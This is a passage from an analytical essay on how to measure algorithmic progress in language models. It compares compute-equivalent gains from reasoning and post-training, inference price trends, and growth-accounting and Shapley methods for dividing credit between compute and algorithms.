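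One of their examples is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes a few worked solutions and the model imitates them by reasoning step by step. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, this improved the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM language model by more than enlarging the model to 540 billion parameters did. Google trained both versions on 780 billion tokens, so the larger one took 540/62, or about 9, times as much training compute. The technique's gain is therefore equivalent to at least a roughly 9-fold increase in training compute.

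That figure is probably too high. The method assumes that developers divide compute well between parameters and text, and 780 billion tokens is far too little text for 540 billion parameters. Under the 2022 scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues, a well-balanced model could achieve the same improvement in loss with about 3 times as much compute, rather than 9 times.

The technique also saves no inference compute in this example. The larger model needs about nine times as many operations per token, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that chain-of-thought prompting makes answers up to ten times as long, so a user would pay roughly the same for either approach.

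They found a wide range of gains and costs:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Inference compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9× on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
| Learning to use tools such as a calculator and search engine | Over 20× on facts and mathematics | 0.1% | 1× |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | About 10× | 2.5% | 1× |
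| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a second model | Over 26× on mathematics | 0.05% | 200× |
| Searching through possible actions and testing them | Over 10× on programming | None | 80× |
| Learning to follow instructions from human feedback | Over 3,900× on following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | 1× |

Ho summarizes the usual gain from one technique as 5- to 30-fold. These are gains on the tasks each technique suits best. For example, the model that learned to use tools did not get significantly better at translation, even though it had access to a translation system. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the chain-of-thought calculation with newer models, they found smaller gains. They did not calculate the combined gain from several techniques, so the range cannot be converted into a yearly rate.

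The conversion fails when the original model cannot do a task at all. No amount of extra pre-training would let a plain language model operate laboratory equipment, so a system that can do this has no meaningful compute-equivalent gain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* goes further and lists reasoning training among the changes that are "not really quantifiable" as efficiency. That seems too strong for tests on which larger models steadily improve without reasoning, because researchers can estimate how much larger such a model would need to be to match one trained to reason.

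### Reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Anson Ho and Arden Berg, 2025) estimated this improvement by comparing o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length, with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor.

One analysis fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate the compute needed to reach o1's score. Dividing that estimate by GPT-4o's pre-training compute gave a ratio of about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The analysis repeated the calculation with other pairs of models and two mathematics tests, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME. The ratios ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

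Ho and Berg think training a model to reason most likely added less than 20% to the training compute of the model it came from. The larger increase is in the compute used to generate answers. They compared two Anthropic models, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has an optional extended thinking mode. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking multiplied Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output by a further 10 to 20.

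Ho and Berg also used the two modes to separate the effects of training and reasoning, attributing the newer model's gain without extended thinking to its training and the additional gain with extended thinking to longer reasoning. The two contributions were roughly equal on a logarithmic scale, so a 10-fold gain would be the product of about a 3-fold gain from each.

All these estimates depend on guesses about which model each reasoning model came from. Anthropic called Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the company may have changed more than the reasoning training. The fitted curve also overstates the value of extra compute, because the larger GPT models had better algorithms too. The old method might therefore have needed even more compute to match o1, and the 10-fold estimate could be too low.

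The gain also varies by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. GeoBench, in which a model guesses where someone took a photograph, showed little improvement. Mathematics showed some of the largest improvements, perhaps because a computer can easily check the answers during training.

Training and inference compute are also hard to separate. Researchers count the compute a model uses to generate answers during reinforcement learning as training compute, even though answering a user involves the same work. Developers can also train the next model on a reasoning model's answers. Ho and Berg note that DeepSeek-V3 was trained partly on answers from a reasoning model built on its predecessor. Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with R1, the reasoning model built from it, would therefore miss part of the benefit of reasoning.

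### Better training or longer answers

Ho and Berg's equal split credits training with some of the effect of longer answers, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes more than its predecessor even without extended thinking. Toby Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* uses the same two models and corrects for this.

Ord plotted the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, with tokens on a logarithmic axis, and drew a straight line through them. The older model's score was slightly below this line. Ord attributes the vertical gap, which is the improvement at the same answer length, to reinforcement learning. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

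| Benchmark | Gain at the same answer length (percentage points) | Further gain from longer answers (percentage points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, a set of difficult high-school competition problems, the total gain was 34 points. If researchers hold only training compute roughly equal, they will attribute the whole gain to a better method. If they also hold answer length equal, they will attribute 6 points to the method and the other 28 to using up to 30 times as much inference compute.

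To find out how much the 28-point gain depended on the new training, researchers would also need the older model's score with 30 times as many tokens. If the older model could not use the extra tokens, the gain required both the training and the extra compute. If it could do nearly as well by making 30 attempts and choosing the most common answer, the gain came mainly from compute. OpenAI's published charts for o1 do not settle this because, as Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains, repeated attempts can also produce a nearly straight line when compute is on a logarithmic axis. The essay offers an educated guess that o1 does better than repeated attempts would.

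The exact shares are uncertain because they come from one pair of models, and Ord had to extend the line to shorter answers than the newer model gave. A straight line also cannot be right near 0% or 100%, but Ord found that with S-shaped curves, longer answers still account for the larger share of the gain. If Anthropic also improved the newer model in other ways, reinforcement learning would account for even less of the gain at a fixed answer length.

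Extra reinforcement learning also appears to improve scores less than the same proportional increase in inference compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's results that multiplying reinforcement-learning compute by 10,000 typically raises scores as much as multiplying inference compute by 100. Ord cites a version of the AIME mathematics test on which scores rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement-learning compute grew 10,000-fold. The first 1,000-fold increase came from training o1 and the last tenfold increase from o3, which may have started from a different model.

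Developers could make such increases at first because reinforcement learning used so little compute that they could scale it up 10- or even 100-fold before doubling total training compute. Once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. From then on, improving a model through reinforcement learning also means greatly increasing its training compute.

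Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast. An answer that takes 30 times as much compute today may therefore take much less in a year or two.

Longer answers can also reflect larger tasks. A model usually writes more to complete a day's work than to answer a short question, and a person would also take longer. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* therefore proposes comparing a model's cost with the cost of a person doing the same task, and attributes a gain to inference scaling only if the model's cost rises as a fraction of the human cost. This distinction helps correct general claims about AI progress, but it does not change Ord's split, because both Claude models answered the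 same questions.

### The falling price of a given score

Outsiders can rarely see how much computation an answer takes, but they can see what it costs. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used prices to estimate how fast inference efficiency is improving. (Hans Gundlach also led the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.) They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price that any provider charged at the time. This counts the long reasoning that a price per token would miss. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

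$$\ln(\text{cost}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}} + \beta_2 t$$

where $t$ is the date in years. The cost of a fixed score falls by a factor of $e^{-\beta_2}$ a year. In the main analysis, they left out any model for which an earlier one offered a higher score at a lower cost.

Competition may lead a provider to cut its price without using less computation. To limit this effect, the researchers looked separately at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Any company can sell access to such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They then divided the fall in price by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware.

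| Benchmark | Yearly price reduction, all models | Open-weight models only | Open-weight models, adjusted for hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6× (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.2× (1.5 to 6.8) |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7× (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7× (1.9 to 11.3) | 3.3× (1.4 to 7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 4.7× (0.7 to 32.2) | Too little data | Too little data |

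The ranges are 90% intervals. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that inference efficiency improves about threefold a year. Their hardware adjustment seems slightly too large, because they assume that the cost of a given amount of hardware performance falls by 30% a year. According to the title of the Epoch AI analysis they cite, performance per dollar rises by 30% a year, which lowers cost by only 23%. Dividing by 1.3 instead of 1.43 would give adjusted estimates of 3.5 and 3.6.

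The choice of models matters much more. When the researchers included every open-weight model, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year. After the hardware adjustment, the factor was 0.85, which would mean efficiency got slightly worse. They suggest that many developers were trying to improve something other than price, such as speed. If so, the threefold estimate describes the cheapest models available at a given score, not typical ones.

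The rate also depends on the score, as it does for training compute. Across all models, including closed ones, the price of reaching scores in the highest range on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold a year for the lowest range.

Gundlach and colleagues cite as outside support a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency between 2023 and 2025, after accounting for hardware, but that is only about 1.8-fold a year. Prices also reflect faster software and better use of chips, so part of the threefold fall in prices may not come from using fewer operations.

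Although reaching a given score became cheaper, the researchers estimate that the cost of running frontier models on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. When they compared models at equal cost, GPQA Diamond scores improved about half as fast as they did without adjusting for cost. The slowdown was smaller on the other two benchmarks. Adjusting for cost made no difference among the seven models they class as frontier on GPQA Diamond, though seven is too few to show much.

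### Why training and inference efficiency differ

Training efficiency and inference efficiency can move in opposite directions, so the threefold yearly gain in inference efficiency does not by itself confirm Ho and colleagues' estimate for training, which is also about threefold. A model with $N$ active parameters uses about $6N$ operations per training token and about $2N$ per generated token. A developer can therefore reduce the compute needed for each answer by training a smaller model on more text.

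Under the 2022 scaling law, a developer who starts from the best split of compute between parameters and training text can halve the number of parameters and reach the same loss by training on 2.4 times as much text. Training then takes about 20% more compute and each answer takes half as much, so training efficiency falls and inference efficiency doubles without any new algorithm.

Reasoning has the opposite effect. Suppose a developer wants the improvement that Ho and Berg value at 10 times the pre-training compute. Spending that much on pre-training would require about 3 times as many parameters, and each answer would take about 3 times as much compute. With reasoning, training compute hardly changes, but suppose each answer takes 30 times as much. If training the original model takes 1 unit of compute and answering all its users takes $u$, the totals are

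$$10 + 3u \quad \text{for the larger model}, \qquad 1 + 30u \quad \text{for the reasoning model}$$

The reasoning model takes less compute overall only if $u$ is below one third. With heavy use, the larger model would take less, if the developer could find enough text to train it. A compute-equivalent gain of 10 in training therefore does not necessarily reduce the total compute the developer needs.

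In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes accepts the threefold rate of decline in inference costs but attributes most of it to distillation from ever-better large models. This is consistent with the faster price falls at high scores, for which Gundlach and colleagues suggest distillation and mixture-of-experts designs as possible causes. But prices alone cannot distinguish between these causes, and Byrnes does not measure distillation's share. If he is right, further price falls depend on someone continuing to use compute to train better large models.

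Direct measurements were still scarce in late 2026. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) needed an estimate of how fast inference efficiency improves, because it determines how much work AI systems can do on a fixed stock of chips. The main source was *The Price of Progress*, which estimates 3.2-fold a year on GPQA Diamond. Because that figure comes from a small set of open-weight models over a short period, Tadepalli combined it with three estimates of training efficiency, while acknowledging that these measure something else. The combined rate is about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5- to 7.5-fold.

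## Whether the gains can be divided into shares

The share of AI's progress that came from algorithms depends on how fast algorithms improved, how fast compute grew, and how the two combine. A figure such as "training becomes three times as efficient each year" is an estimate of only the first. Researchers have divided the credit using growth accounting, a method from economics, and Shapley values, an averaging rule from game theory.

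### Growth accounting

In 1957 the economist Robert Solow asked how much of the growth in American output came from using more labour and machinery. He weighted the growth of each input by its share of national income, added the results and subtracted the total from the growth in output. He attributed the remainder, which economists now call the Solow residual, to technical change. It made up about seven-eighths of the growth in output per hour of work between 1909 and 1949. Because the residual is calculated by subtraction, it also includes any errors in measuring the inputs.

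Algorithmic progress, as most studies of AI define it, is a residual of the same kind. Training compute takes the place of labour and machinery, and effective compute takes the place of output. Because gains from compute and algorithms multiply, the two contributions add up only on a logarithmic scale. If compute grows by a factor of $c$ a year and efficiency by a factor of $g$, then

$$\text{share of algorithms} = \frac{\ln g}{\ln g + \ln c}$$

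Sevilla and Roldán's estimate for notable models gives a $c$ of 4.1. Estimates of $g$ range from 1.57, in Patel and Han's small experiments, to 10, which is Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The share of algorithms then ranges from about a quarter to more than three-fifths:

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Share of algorithms |
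|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Benchmark scores of small models, with recipes and corpora from 2019 to 2025 | 1.57× | 24% |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Loss compared with LSTMs, 2012 to 2023, extrapolated to large budgets | 2.1× | 34% |
| Ho and colleagues | Perplexity of published language models, 2012 to 2023 | 3× | 44% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark scores of recent models, with some post-training | 6× | 56% |
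| Anson Ho's best guess | All training, including post-training | 10× | 62% |

These rates cover different periods and are based on different measures of performance, so they are not five estimates of the same quantity. The growth rate for compute is an average for 2010 to May 2024, a period that does not match every row.

The uncertainty in a single estimate can be as large as the differences between the rows. The updated interval for Ho and colleagues' rate runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, which would put algorithms' share of the growth in effective compute between 22% and 75%. The share also depends on which models are counted. For most of the best-performing models after GPT-4, compute grew by less than 1.6-fold a year. At that pace, a 3-fold yearly gain in efficiency would account for at least 70% of the growth instead of 44%.

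Ho and colleagues made a similar calculation for 2014 to 2023, combining their 22,000-fold gain from algorithms with million-fold growth in compute. They attribute slightly under two-thirds of the total to compute. On a logarithmic scale the figure is 58%, which leaves 42% for algorithms.

Solow could take his weights from statistics on wages and profits, but AI researchers have to estimate the value of compute. An error in the scaling exponent shifts credit between compute and algorithms. In the earlier example, in which reducible loss falls by 26% a year while compute grows fourfold, algorithms get 77% of the credit if the exponent is 0.05, 54% if it is 0.10, and 31% if it is 0.15.

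### Why the order matters

Growth accounting assumes that a better method multiplies the value of every FLOP by the same factor. If a method helps more at larger scale, the credit depends on which change comes first. Suppose that a model's score on some test depends on its method and its compute like this:

| | Old compute | New compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 10 | 20 |
| New method | 15 | 40 |

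The score rises by 30 points in total, and the developer ends up with the same model whichever change comes first. If the developer adds compute first, the score goes from 10 to 20, and the new method then takes it from 20 to 40, so compute adds 10 points and the method adds 20. If the developer changes the method first, the score goes from 10 to 15, and the extra compute then takes it from 15 to 40, so compute adds 25 points and the method adds 5.

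The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953 for a similar problem, dividing a team's winnings among its members. His rule takes each member's contribution in every possible order of joining and averages them. Here that gives

$$\text{compute} = \frac{10 + 25}{2} = 17.5, \qquad \text{method} = \frac{20 + 5}{2} = 12.5$$

or 58% and 42% of the improvement. Erdil and Besiroglu used this rule for image classifiers, averaging over the six possible orders of compute, data and algorithms. They point out that no other rule satisfies certain reasonable conditions at once. For example, the shares have to add up to the whole, and the rule has to treat all the inputs alike.

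Shapley's rule divides the credit consistently, but it doesn't show how much of the gain each input caused. In the example, compute alone adds 10 points and the method alone adds 5, and the remaining 15 points appear only when the developer changes both. The rule gives each input half of those 15 points by convention. A different convention, such as dividing them in proportion to 10 and 5, would fit the scores equally well.

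Taking logarithms makes the shares independent of order only when the gains multiply. If the final score were 30 instead of 40, compute would double the score and the method would raise it by half, whichever came first. With a final score of 40, the order still matters on a logarithmic scale, and compute's Shapley share rises from 58% to 60%.

The figures in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* allow the same calculation for language models. The paper estimates that the methods of 2023 give a gain over the LSTM of only about 20-fold at $10^{16}$ FLOP, compared with 3,360-fold at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, its typical budget for 2023. If compute grew 4.1-fold a year, the typical budget ten years earlier was about $10^{16}$ FLOP. The shares of the logarithmic growth in effective compute over those ten years are then:

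| Order of the changes | Share of compute | Share of algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first, then methods | 63% | 37% |
| Methods first, then compute | 87% | 13% |
| Shapley average | 75% | 25% |

Growth accounting corresponds to the first row, because it combines the growth in compute with the gain at the final budget. That order gives algorithms the largest share whenever a gain grows with scale. All three rows depend on the extrapolated LSTM line, so they are no more certain than the 3,360-fold total.

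For other kinds of software, researchers can often run both old and new algorithms on both old and new hardware. The optimization solvers gained 50-fold from better algorithms and 20-fold from better hardware, so algorithms account for 57% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Erdil and Besiroglu also cite a 9-fold gain from algorithms for linear programming, an easier type of problem, which puts the algorithms' share at 42%. In a similar comparison for chess programs, hardware contributed about twice as much as software.

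Researchers can easily test new neural network methods on an old compute budget. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy took a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and trained it with modern techniques, which cut its error rate by 60% without making the network larger. When he tried a tiny Vision Transformer with the same compute, it did badly. So some later methods would have helped in 1989, but others needed compute that nobody had then. Testing an old method on a new budget is far more expensive, so for large language models researchers have to estimate that score with a fitted formula.

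### Published shares for images and language

Erdil and Besiroglu used their fitted equation to predict accuracy for every mixture of old and new inputs, then calculated Shapley shares for pairs of well-known networks. ResNeXt-101, a convolutional network from 2016, was trained on the standard ImageNet pictures. BiT-L, another convolutional network, and ViT-e, a very large Vision Transformer, were trained on far bigger collections.

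| Older network | Newer network | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | No change |
| AlexNet | BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e | 30% | 42% | 28% |

Epoch AI summarizes the results as roughly 45% from compute, 45% from algorithms and 10% from data. That describes the comparisons between AlexNet and the largest later networks fairly well, but not the other pairs, in which the share from algorithms ranges from 25% to 71%. When Erdil and Besiroglu instead measured accuracy in log-odds, which stretch out differences near 0% and 100%, most shares changed by only a percentage point or two.

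Ho and colleagues calculated the same kind of shares for language models. In the table, the share for compute is the sum of their shares for parameters and training tokens. The oldest model is a recurrent neural network, the family of designs that includes the LSTM.

| Older model | Newer model | Algorithms | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 41% | 59% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 19% | 81% |
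| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 | 11% | 89% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 | 5% | 95% |
| Transformer (2018) | Gopher | 13% | 87% |

Across all their pairs, compute accounts for 60% to 95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5% to 40%. Most of these shares for algorithms are well below the 42% that the same researchers' growth accounting implies. One likely reason is that the newer models in the table used unusually large amounts of compute, whereas growth accounting uses the average trend. GPT-3's training, for example, took about 24 times the compute that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives as typical for 2023, three years later. The Shapley shares also divide the fall in predicted perplexity, while growth accounting divides the growth in effective compute.

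In both fields, the share of algorithms is smaller for pairs of more recent models. Ho and colleagues think the share fell because developers began to increase compute much faster, not because algorithms improved more slowly. They base this on tests of whether efficiency rose at a different rate before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. The central estimate was always higher for the later period, though usually by too little for their data to distinguish from no change. If compute growth slowed again, the share of algorithms would rise even if algorithms improved no faster than before.

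The Shapley shares are also limited by the equations used to calculate them. In Ho and colleagues' equation, algorithms provide the same compute-equivalent gain at every scale, which excludes the kind of interaction that makes order matter in the LSTM case. The only remaining interaction comes from measuring perplexity on a linear scale and from combining two separate error terms.

### The choice of reference algorithm

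Even the rate of algorithmic progress can depend on the older method used for comparison. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that share one design and differ only in compute, which grows along the usual trend. Their compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over dense Transformers stays at 2-fold in the paper's model.

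The 63% comes almost entirely from growth in compute. By the paper's fitted exponents, the gain of an early Transformer over an LSTM grows as $C^{0.33}$, and

$$4.1^{0.33} \approx 1.6$$

which is close to the reported rate. A third reference gives a rate that changes over time. Compared with a Transformer that follows the Kaplan rule, the paper's formula gives growth of about 4% a year near $10^{19}$ FLOP and about 55% a year near the 2023 budget. The newer models have the same design throughout.

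A forecast that uses the wrong reference algorithm could be far off. If chip supplies stopped growing and developers kept training these Transformers on the same budget, a forecast based on the LSTM comparison would predict a further 63% gain in efficiency each year, but the models would not improve at all. The paper makes the general point that fast improvement over a fixed old algorithm does not guarantee any progress over current models.

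Steven Byrnes gives a similar example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and change nothing but scale until 2025, while the Transformer's advantage becomes ten times larger. Byrnes says that Ho and colleagues' method would record the tenfold rise as algorithmic progress after 2018, at what he gives as 50% a year. (Tenfold over seven years is closer to 39%.)

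A commenter on the essay doubted that the method would make this mistake. The data contain many models from after 2018 that vary in date and compute, so if later Transformers did no better than earlier ones with equal compute, the regression should find no progress in that period. The objection is right in principle, and it rules out the simplest version of Byrnes's claim. But the commenter acknowledged that in practice the correlation between date and compute makes the results very noisy. The regression also fits one scaling exponent to LSTMs and Transformers together, so it cannot represent a steeper line for Transformers. Some of that extra steepness could end up in the coefficient for time.

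Updating the reference solves part of the problem. Economists do this with price indices, comparing each year with the one before instead of with a distant base year. An AI researcher could compare each year's best method with the previous year's, using the current budget. In Byrnes's example, this would record one large gain in 2018 and none afterwards. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM at about 77-fold for 2017 budgets, and later growth in that advantage would count as a benefit of compute. But the yearly gains would no longer multiply to the full gain over the LSTM at today's scale, so a researcher has to choose between measuring the rate of recent discoveries and measuring the total improvement over the old method.

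### Matching a new method or saving compute at an old level

Two comparisons between the same pair of methods can also give different gains. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (Anson Ho, 2024) distinguishes how much more compute the algorithms of 2020 would need to match the results of 2024 from how much less compute the algorithms of 2024 would need to match the results of 2020. Ho says that people often treat these as the same quantity, but that they may differ, especially over long periods. At the time, he knew of little reliable experimental evidence on the size of the difference.

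The later experiments with LSTMs allow an estimate. Suppose both methods start with the same budget, and their reducible losses fall with exponents $\alpha$ for the old method and $\beta$ for the new one. Let $G_{\text{match}}$ be the factor by which the old method must increase its budget to match the new one. Let $G_{\text{save}}$ be the factor by which the new method can reduce its budget and still match the old one. Then

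$$G_{\text{save}} = \left(G_{\text{match}}\right)^{\alpha/\beta}$$

If the exponents are equal, the two gains are equal as well. If the new method has a steeper line, the old method needs a larger increase than the new method saves. With the rounded coefficients from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for an LSTM and a modern Transformer, the results are:

| Budget for both methods (FLOP) | Increase the LSTM needs to match the Transformer | Saving when the Transformer matches the LSTM |
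|---|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | 15× | 7× |
| $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ | About 3,600× | About 360× |

The first row is within the range of the experiments for the Transformer and close to it for the LSTM. The second row is an extrapolation far beyond that range for both, so it only illustrates how large the difference could become.

The shares also depend on which method's compute is the unit of measurement. When a developer moves from an LSTM trained with $10^{16}$ FLOP to a modern Transformer trained with $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, algorithms account for 37% of the logarithmic growth in effective compute if effective compute is measured in the compute an LSTM would need, and 12% if it is measured in the compute a modern Transformer would need.

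Studies that follow a fixed level of performance measure how much compute newer algorithms save. Examples are Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain at AlexNet's accuracy and the catch-up rates of 16- to 60-fold a year that Aaron Scher estimated for MIRI. The 3,360-fold total for language models instead measures how much more compute older algorithms would need to match newer ones. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the growth-accounting formula would turn Scher's rates into a 66% to 74% share for algorithms, but that share would not describe progress at the frontier.

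The extra compute an old method needs to match a new one is not always larger than the compute the new method saves at the old level of performance. Distillation, for example, saves compute at a level that some model has already reached, without raising the frontier. The first quantity may also be undefined, because an old method with a higher error floor may never match the new one, even though the saving at the old level is finite.

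The difference is small when the two methods scale alike. The exponents for the Retro Transformer and the modern one are 0.089 and 0.093, so a 3-fold gain in one direction would be about 2.9-fold in the other. Direction therefore matters most for changes like the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and for comparisons that cover many years. In their preferred equation, Ho and colleagues assume that the gain is the same at every scale, which makes the two directions equal regardless of the data.

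### Amodei's estimate and the risk of double counting

Some improvements could reasonably count as either better algorithms or more compute. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that innovations were cutting the cost of training a model to a given level of performance about 4-fold a year. Other writers often cite this figure alongside Ho and colleagues' 3-fold rate.

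Amodei calls each such innovation a "compute multiplier". A 2-fold multiplier might let a developer reach 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. He says leading companies regularly find many small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and occasionally one of about 10. For comparison, he cites a rate of 1.68-fold a year from his team's 2020 paper. That matches the 16-month halving time in Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, so it is a rate for image classifiers. He thinks progress has probably sped up since, and adds that the older figure doesn't include efficiency and hardware.

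Amodei's examples include new generations of chips and better ways of running a model on existing chips, so his 4-fold estimate seems to describe the fall in the cost of a given result, which is broader than the fall in the number of operations. If hardware provides 30% more computation per dollar each year, as in Epoch AI's trend, about 3.1-fold would remain for everything else. That is close to Ho and colleagues' rate, but the agreement is weak evidence because Amodei offers his number as a guess and does not say how much of it comes from hardware.

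A product of four factors shows where double counting can arise:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{spending} \times \frac{\text{peak operations}}{\text{dollar}} \times \text{utilization} \times \text{CEG}$$

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. The first three factors together make up training compute, the number of operations performed. Multiplying training compute by a cost multiplier that already includes cheaper chips and better utilization counts those gains twice.

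Byrnes suspects that much of Amodei's figure comes from this sort of overlap. In his first example, a company has 60% utilization and buys more chips. The larger cluster spends more time moving data between chips, so utilization drops to 40%, and engineers then work to bring it back to 60%. If the company doubled its chips, it would end up with twice as many operations per second as before. It could correctly describe this as a 2-fold increase in compute, or as a 1.33-fold increase from buying chips followed by a 1.5-fold gain from engineering. Multiplying the full 2-fold increase by the 1.5-fold gain would give 3, which counts the engineering gain twice.

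Byrnes's other example is low-precision arithmetic, in which chips store each number with fewer digits and so do more operations a second. A company buys chips that support a less precise format, and its engineers change the training method so that the model performs almost as well. If costs fall 1.3-fold, the engineers may call that an algorithmic gain, while an outsider looking at the chips' specifications will attribute it to better hardware. The gain requires both the chips and the new method, so assigning it wholly to either is a matter of choice.

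Byrnes also argues that such gains cannot continue for long, because utilization cannot exceed 100% and a number cannot take up less than one bit. The utilization figures that a commenter collected support him, because they range from 30% to 55%, and moving from the lowest to the highest would be a less than 2-fold gain.

Byrnes's objection to the size of Amodei's claim is weaker. He reads the essay as implying a gain of at least about 3,000-fold over seven years, and finds that implausible. Commenters replied that Amodei gave 4-fold a year as the rate at the time of writing, not for the whole period. Amodei's remark that progress has sped up supports their reading. If the yearly rate had risen steadily from 1.68-fold in 2020 to 4-fold in 2025, the total gain over those five years would be about 120-fold, compared with about 1,000-fold at a constant 4-fold. Byrnes answered that he would be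 surprised by such an acceleration, since there were probably more easy improvements to find in 2020. Scher wrote in the same discussion that he would not be surprised if progress had become much faster.

In the essay, Amodei uses the 4-fold rate to argue that DeepSeek-V3's low training cost was in line with earlier trends. He does not multiply the rate by growth in compute, and including hardware can make sense when comparing costs. Byrnes explains how the figure could lead to double counting but has no direct evidence of how Amodei arrived at it. The risk is clearest for forecasters who multiply the essay's 4-fold figure by a separate estimate of growth in training compute.

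Gains from algorithms are also hard to separate from gains from data. One commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that AlphaGo Zero produced its own training data by playing against itself, so its better data came from a better algorithm. In reinforcement learning on tasks written by people, the tasks and the training method would each achieve little without the other. Dividing the improvement between them raises the same problem as dividing the 15 shared points.

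### Questions that have a definite answer

Some questions about algorithms and compute need no rule for dividing credit. Once a researcher specifies the old method, the new method, the test and the compute budget, the saving from switching is a definite number, even if it is hard to measure. For example, the modern Transformer needs roughly one-seventh of the compute to match an LSTM trained with $10^{16}$ FLOP. The increase in compute that the old method would need to match the new one is also definite, if the old method can reach that level at all, though for large models researchers usually have to estimate it by extrapolation.

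The choice of test matters as much as the choice of methods. Ho notes in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* that perplexity fell fairly steadily, while the length of text that models could process grew slowly until about 2022 and then very quickly. A study would therefore find smooth progress or a sudden jump depending on which of the two it measured. Amodei similarly calls his own figures a crude average that hides the different strengths of different models.

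Shares can also be definite in special cases. If a new method gives the same gain at every budget, the order of the changes does not affect the shares of growth in effective compute. Within the tested range, this is nearly true of the small improvements made to Transformers after 2017. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that those improvements and mixture-of-experts designs together gave a 2.6-fold gain by 2023. Compute growing 4.1-fold a year would have increased about 4,750-fold over the same six years, so these changes account for about 10% of the combined logarithmic growth. That figure leaves out better data and the correction to the Kaplan rule, and it would be higher with a larger estimate for mixture-of-experts models. Patel and Han found that recipes and corpora have mostly additive effects, so a benchmark gain can reasonably be divided between the two at the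 one budget where they tested every combination.

When gains do depend on scale, it is often more useful to ask what would have happened without one of the changes. In the example with scores of 10, 20, 15 and 40, a developer without the extra compute would have scored 15, losing 25 of the 30 points gained. A developer without the new method would have scored 20, losing 20 of the 30. So 83% of the improvement required the extra compute and 67% required the new method. These figures add up to more than 100% because much of the improvement required both. The claims that most progress required more compute and that most progress required better algorithms can therefore both be true.

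Answering even this question for the actual history of AI also requires assuming, as the example does, that the developer would have had the same new method without the extra compute. But researchers may need large experiments to find such a method.

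## How far algorithmic progress itself depends on compute

Growth accounting and Shapley values divide the credit for improvements that have already happened, but forecasters and regulators usually need to know how algorithms would have developed if compute had grown more slowly.

Growth accounting can credit algorithms with gains that also depended on compute. Suppose a company finds a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 3, but only because it had enough compute for thousands of test runs. Growth accounting would still attribute the whole threefold gain to algorithms. Increases in compute can also depend on algorithms, since a developer may need new methods before it can use more chips in one training run.

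### Testing ideas takes compute
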